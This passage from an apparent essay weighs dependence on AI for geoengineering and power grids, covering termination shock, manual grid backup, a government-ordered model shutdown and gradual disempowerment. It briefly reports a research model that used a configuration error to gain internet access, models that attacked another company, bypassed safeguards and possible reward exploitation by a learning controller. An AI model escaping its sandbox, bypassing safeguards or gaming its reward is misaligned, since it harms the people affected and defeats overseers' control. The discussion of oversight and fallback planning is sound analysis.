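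Schroeder de Witt and Hornigold (2019), in *Stratospheric Aerosol Injection as a Deep Reinforcement Learning Problem*, proposed using a learning system to plan the injections. They feared that crude plans could have catastrophic effects in some regions and cause conflict between countries. Their system would learn by trial and error on a neural network that imitates a climate model, and would be rewarded for good results. It might find a pattern of injections that spares a region from drought. But somebody would have to decide how much each region's losses count in the reward, and the system might learn to exploit errors in the imitation.

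If the computers failed, an official with the temperature record and a calculator could keep applying the simple rule, since it needs only a few sums a year. A neural network that sets many injections at once needs far too many calculations for anyone to do by hand.

A bigger danger is that the spraying itself might stop. The warming it had masked would then return quickly, which researchers call termination shock. *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering* (Parker and Irvine, 2018) cites simulations in which about a quarter of the eventual warming from a sudden change arrives within a year and half within a decade. People are now warming the planet by 0.27°C per decade, and that would continue if they were still emitting.

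| Warming masked when spraying stops | Returns in the first decade | Total if today's warming continues | Compared with today's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4°C | 0.2°C | 0.47°C | 1.7 times |
| 1°C | 0.5°C | 0.77°C | 2.9 times |
| 2°C | 1.0°C | 1.27°C | 4.7 times |

The totals are slightly too high, because the particles would take a year or more to fall out. Even so, plants, animals and farmers would have much less time to adapt than they have now.

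Parker and Irvine suggest that the danger starts at roughly 0.4°C of masked warming. A programme that masked all new warming at today's rate would reach that level in about 15 years. Contrary to a common claim, people could still end it safely, but only slowly. Adding no more than 0.2°C per decade would take 50 years for each degree masked, so ending a programme that masked 2°C would take a century.

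Parker and Irvine think termination shock is much less likely than most writers assume. A month after spraying stopped, about 92% of the particles would still be in the air, and more than half would remain after eight months. Another country with spare aircraft could therefore resume spraying before the temperature rose much. At the high end of cost estimates, the equipment would cost $50 billion and each year's spraying $12.5 billion. The United States or China could pay for this with less than 1% of its output, even after a disaster that destroyed 70% of its economy.

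This is a good answer to the fear that terrorists might bomb an airfield, but a weaker one to the risk of software failure. Parker and Irvine accept that a cyberattack might disable a whole system at once, and spare aircraft would be of little use if they relied on the same faulty controller. They also acknowledge that governments sometimes neglect obvious precautions, as they did before the flooding of New Orleans and the Fukushima nuclear accident.

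Backup capacity would also make the programme harder to stop on purpose. If the particles caused droughts in one country, that country could not end the spraying as long as others were willing and able to continue. If more countries had their own aircraft, the risk of termination shock would fall, but poor countries would have less say in whether the spraying continued.

### What grid operators can do by hand

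Power grids have long used automatic equipment, and much of it doesn't need a central computer. When a line short-circuits, a nearby relay disconnects it within a fraction of a second. At many power stations, other devices adjust the output within seconds if supply and demand no longer match. No person could react that fast, but the devices keep working if the control room fails. Operators can do much of the slower work themselves by phoning power stations, sending crews to substations and cutting off some districts to save the rest.

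In December 2015, hackers took over the control systems of Ukrainian power companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations and closed the switches by hand, restoring power within about six hours, but the control centres did not fully recover for months. Kim Zetter reported in Wired in 2016 that many American grid systems had no manual backup, so a similar attack there might do more harm.

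Operators also have to know that something is wrong. In August 2003, the alarm software failed at FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company, and the operators didn't notice for more than an hour. In that time, several power lines sagged into trees and disconnected. Other companies phoned to warn them, but the operators saw no alarms and didn't realize how serious the problem was. The regional coordinator's software for checking the grid was also down for much of the afternoon. About 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power.

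Overgrown trees and poor training were also to blame. Still, investigators concluded that the operators could probably have prevented the blackout, which cut off 61,800 megawatts, by cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron in time. They could have done this by hand, but they didn't know they needed to.

Manual control gets harder as a grid moves from a few large power stations to many small devices. If each call takes two minutes, five operators can phone 50 power stations in 20 minutes. Phoning a million homes with batteries would take them about nine months, working day and night. Manufacturers could reduce the problem by building in a safe setting that each battery uses when it stops receiving instructions. But somebody has to decide on this setting before a failure, and check that a million batteries switching to it at once won't cause another failure.

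### When the supplier stops the machine

A machine can also become unavailable while it still works. Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government ordered the company to deny both to all foreign nationals. The government had learned that Amazon researchers could bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards and use it to find flaws in software, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

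Anthropic's other models kept running. New sessions in its products switched to one of them, but sessions already using Fable 5 ended in an error, am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026) reports.

Fable 5 came back on 1 July, about 18 days after the shutdown. Anthropic had added a filter that it says blocks the reported method in more than 99% of tests, though the filter may also block some harmless requests. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models* reports that the company also promised the government earlier access to models that could affect national security. At first, Mythos 5 returned only for a limited group of American organisations.

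The users included European companies and public authorities, and developers in India who had just begun to try the models. In Business Standard's *Fable 5 shutdown exposes geopolitics of AI access, risks of dependence*, the head of an Indian security firm said that a technology already used by "hundreds of millions" had disappeared "inside ninety minutes". The shutdown is good evidence that access can end without warning, but not of what would happen to a country that relied on the model, which had been out for only three days. Few people can have built much that depended on it by then, and the same shutdown after three years might have done far more damage.

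OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September for a different reason, because one of its research models had used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October without internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

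OpenAI's pause in training its frontier models lasted 11 days. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it had also resumed "internal inference", which means running the trained models for its own use. This suggests the pause affected OpenAI's researchers, not its customers.

OpenAI could stop without serious harm because the main consequence was a delay to its own work. If the same models had been balancing a national grid, switching them off to investigate might have caused a blackout. A company or government in that position would be tempted to leave a suspect machine running. Dependence can therefore make AI more dangerous even if the supply never stops, because people lose the option of switching it off themselves.

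### Influence lost in small steps

In these cases, people at least know they have lost something. Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe a slower loss in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that governments, markets and cultures serve people's interests partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and buy things. As AI takes over these roles, institutions would have less reason to keep people content. Voters and consumers would keep their formal rights but might find it harder to use them.

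A ministry might use AI to write its energy plans because the plans are better, and a bank might use it to choose which wind farms get loans. Each decision could be sensible, but each would mean the organisation needs the consent of fewer people. This could happen without any machine seeking power. The effects could also reinforce one another if, for instance, companies that profit from AI lobbied for rules that increase its use.

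A strike by British coal miners helped to bring down the government in 1974, because power stations could not run without their coal. If machines had dug the coal, the miners would not have had this power. The climate might sometimes benefit if miners had less influence, since they have often used it to keep mines open. But they would also be less able to bargain over what happens to their towns when the mines close.

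Critics answer that people would still own the machines and could use AI advisers to warn them when an institution was working against them. This answer works better for people who own a lot than for those who own nothing. Critics can also point out that machines replaced most farm workers in rich countries while ordinary people gained political rights. However, those workers mostly moved to jobs where employers needed them. Kulveit and colleagues worry about a future in which AI can do nearly all jobs, so the history of farming can't settle the matter.

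Countries that depend on oil revenue are a closer comparison, because their governments need less from taxpayers. Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries with more oil wealth tended to be less democratic. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tracked countries over long periods and found in 2011 that growing reliance on oil had not generally made them less democratic. Governments may treat people worse when they need them less, but the evidence is disputed, and nobody has measured such an effect from AI.

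### What it would cost to refuse help

People already depend on many systems that few of them understand. Roughly half the world's population eats food grown with synthetic nitrogen fertiliser, and hardly anyone could run the factories that make it. Gutoreva and colleagues point out that people have relied on outside aids to thought since the invention of writing, and have often reorganised their mental work rather than getting worse at it. But they think AI is different, because it also weighs evidence and recommends what to do. They warn that taking back independent judgment could eventually become too difficult.

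Refusing AI's help can also do permanent harm. If AI could bring the whole decline in CO2 emissions forward by five years and people decided not to use it, they would emit about 217 Gt more CO2. That would warm the planet by an extra 0.1°C, and most of the warming would last for centuries. Removing that much CO2 would cost about $22 trillion, even at the optimistic price of $100 a tonne. By contrast, a grid company that had become too dependent on AI could train new engineers within a few years.

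This is a strong argument for using AI to design batteries or forecast the wind, since people could later give up the tool with tolerable losses. It is weaker for solar geoengineering, which might take a century to stop. It would also be weaker if Kulveit and colleagues were right, since people who had lost their influence might be unable to regain it. In any case, people who accept the help can also pay to keep an alternative.

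### What it costs to keep a way out

A company that wants to be able to switch its AI off needs people who can take over. Fifty extra engineers at €100,000 each would cost €5 million a year. The Spanish blackout of 2025 caused an estimated €1.6 billion of damage, so the engineers would be worth their pay if they prevented one such blackout every 320 years. Since customers would bear most of the damage, a regulator would probably have to make the company hire the engineers.

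The company also needs a second supplier, and software that can switch between the two. It would have to test both regularly and avoid features that only one offers. Two American suppliers would not protect a European company against an order from Washington. It would need a European model or one it could run on its own computers, and either might be less capable. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* quotes a researcher who says that most European businesses put adoption, productivity and performance ahead of full independence.

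The supplier needs to notice problems early enough to stop the machine safely. After its models attacked another company in July 2026, OpenAI expanded its monitoring. In the most serious cases, it now expects staff to pause suspicious activity if they can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). If a grid ran on such a model, its operators would have to be ready to take over at equally short notice.

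Solar geoengineering would be safest if it masked no more than a few tenths of a degree of warming, but it would then not prevent all the heat damage that a larger programme would. To mask more than that, countries would need spare aircraft, a separate and simple controller, and a plan to cut emissions and remove CO2 quickly enough to end the programme. The spare aircraft would be the cheapest of these, since removing just 1 Gt of CO2 at $100 a tonne would cost twice as much as the $50 billion fleet.

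These backups are of little use unless people practise using them. If AI scheduling cut a country's €10 billion electricity bill by 2%, practising without it for ten days a year would cost about €5.5 million. Operators could start with an hour on a mild night, when demand is low and the AI can quickly take over again, and work up to a full day in winter.
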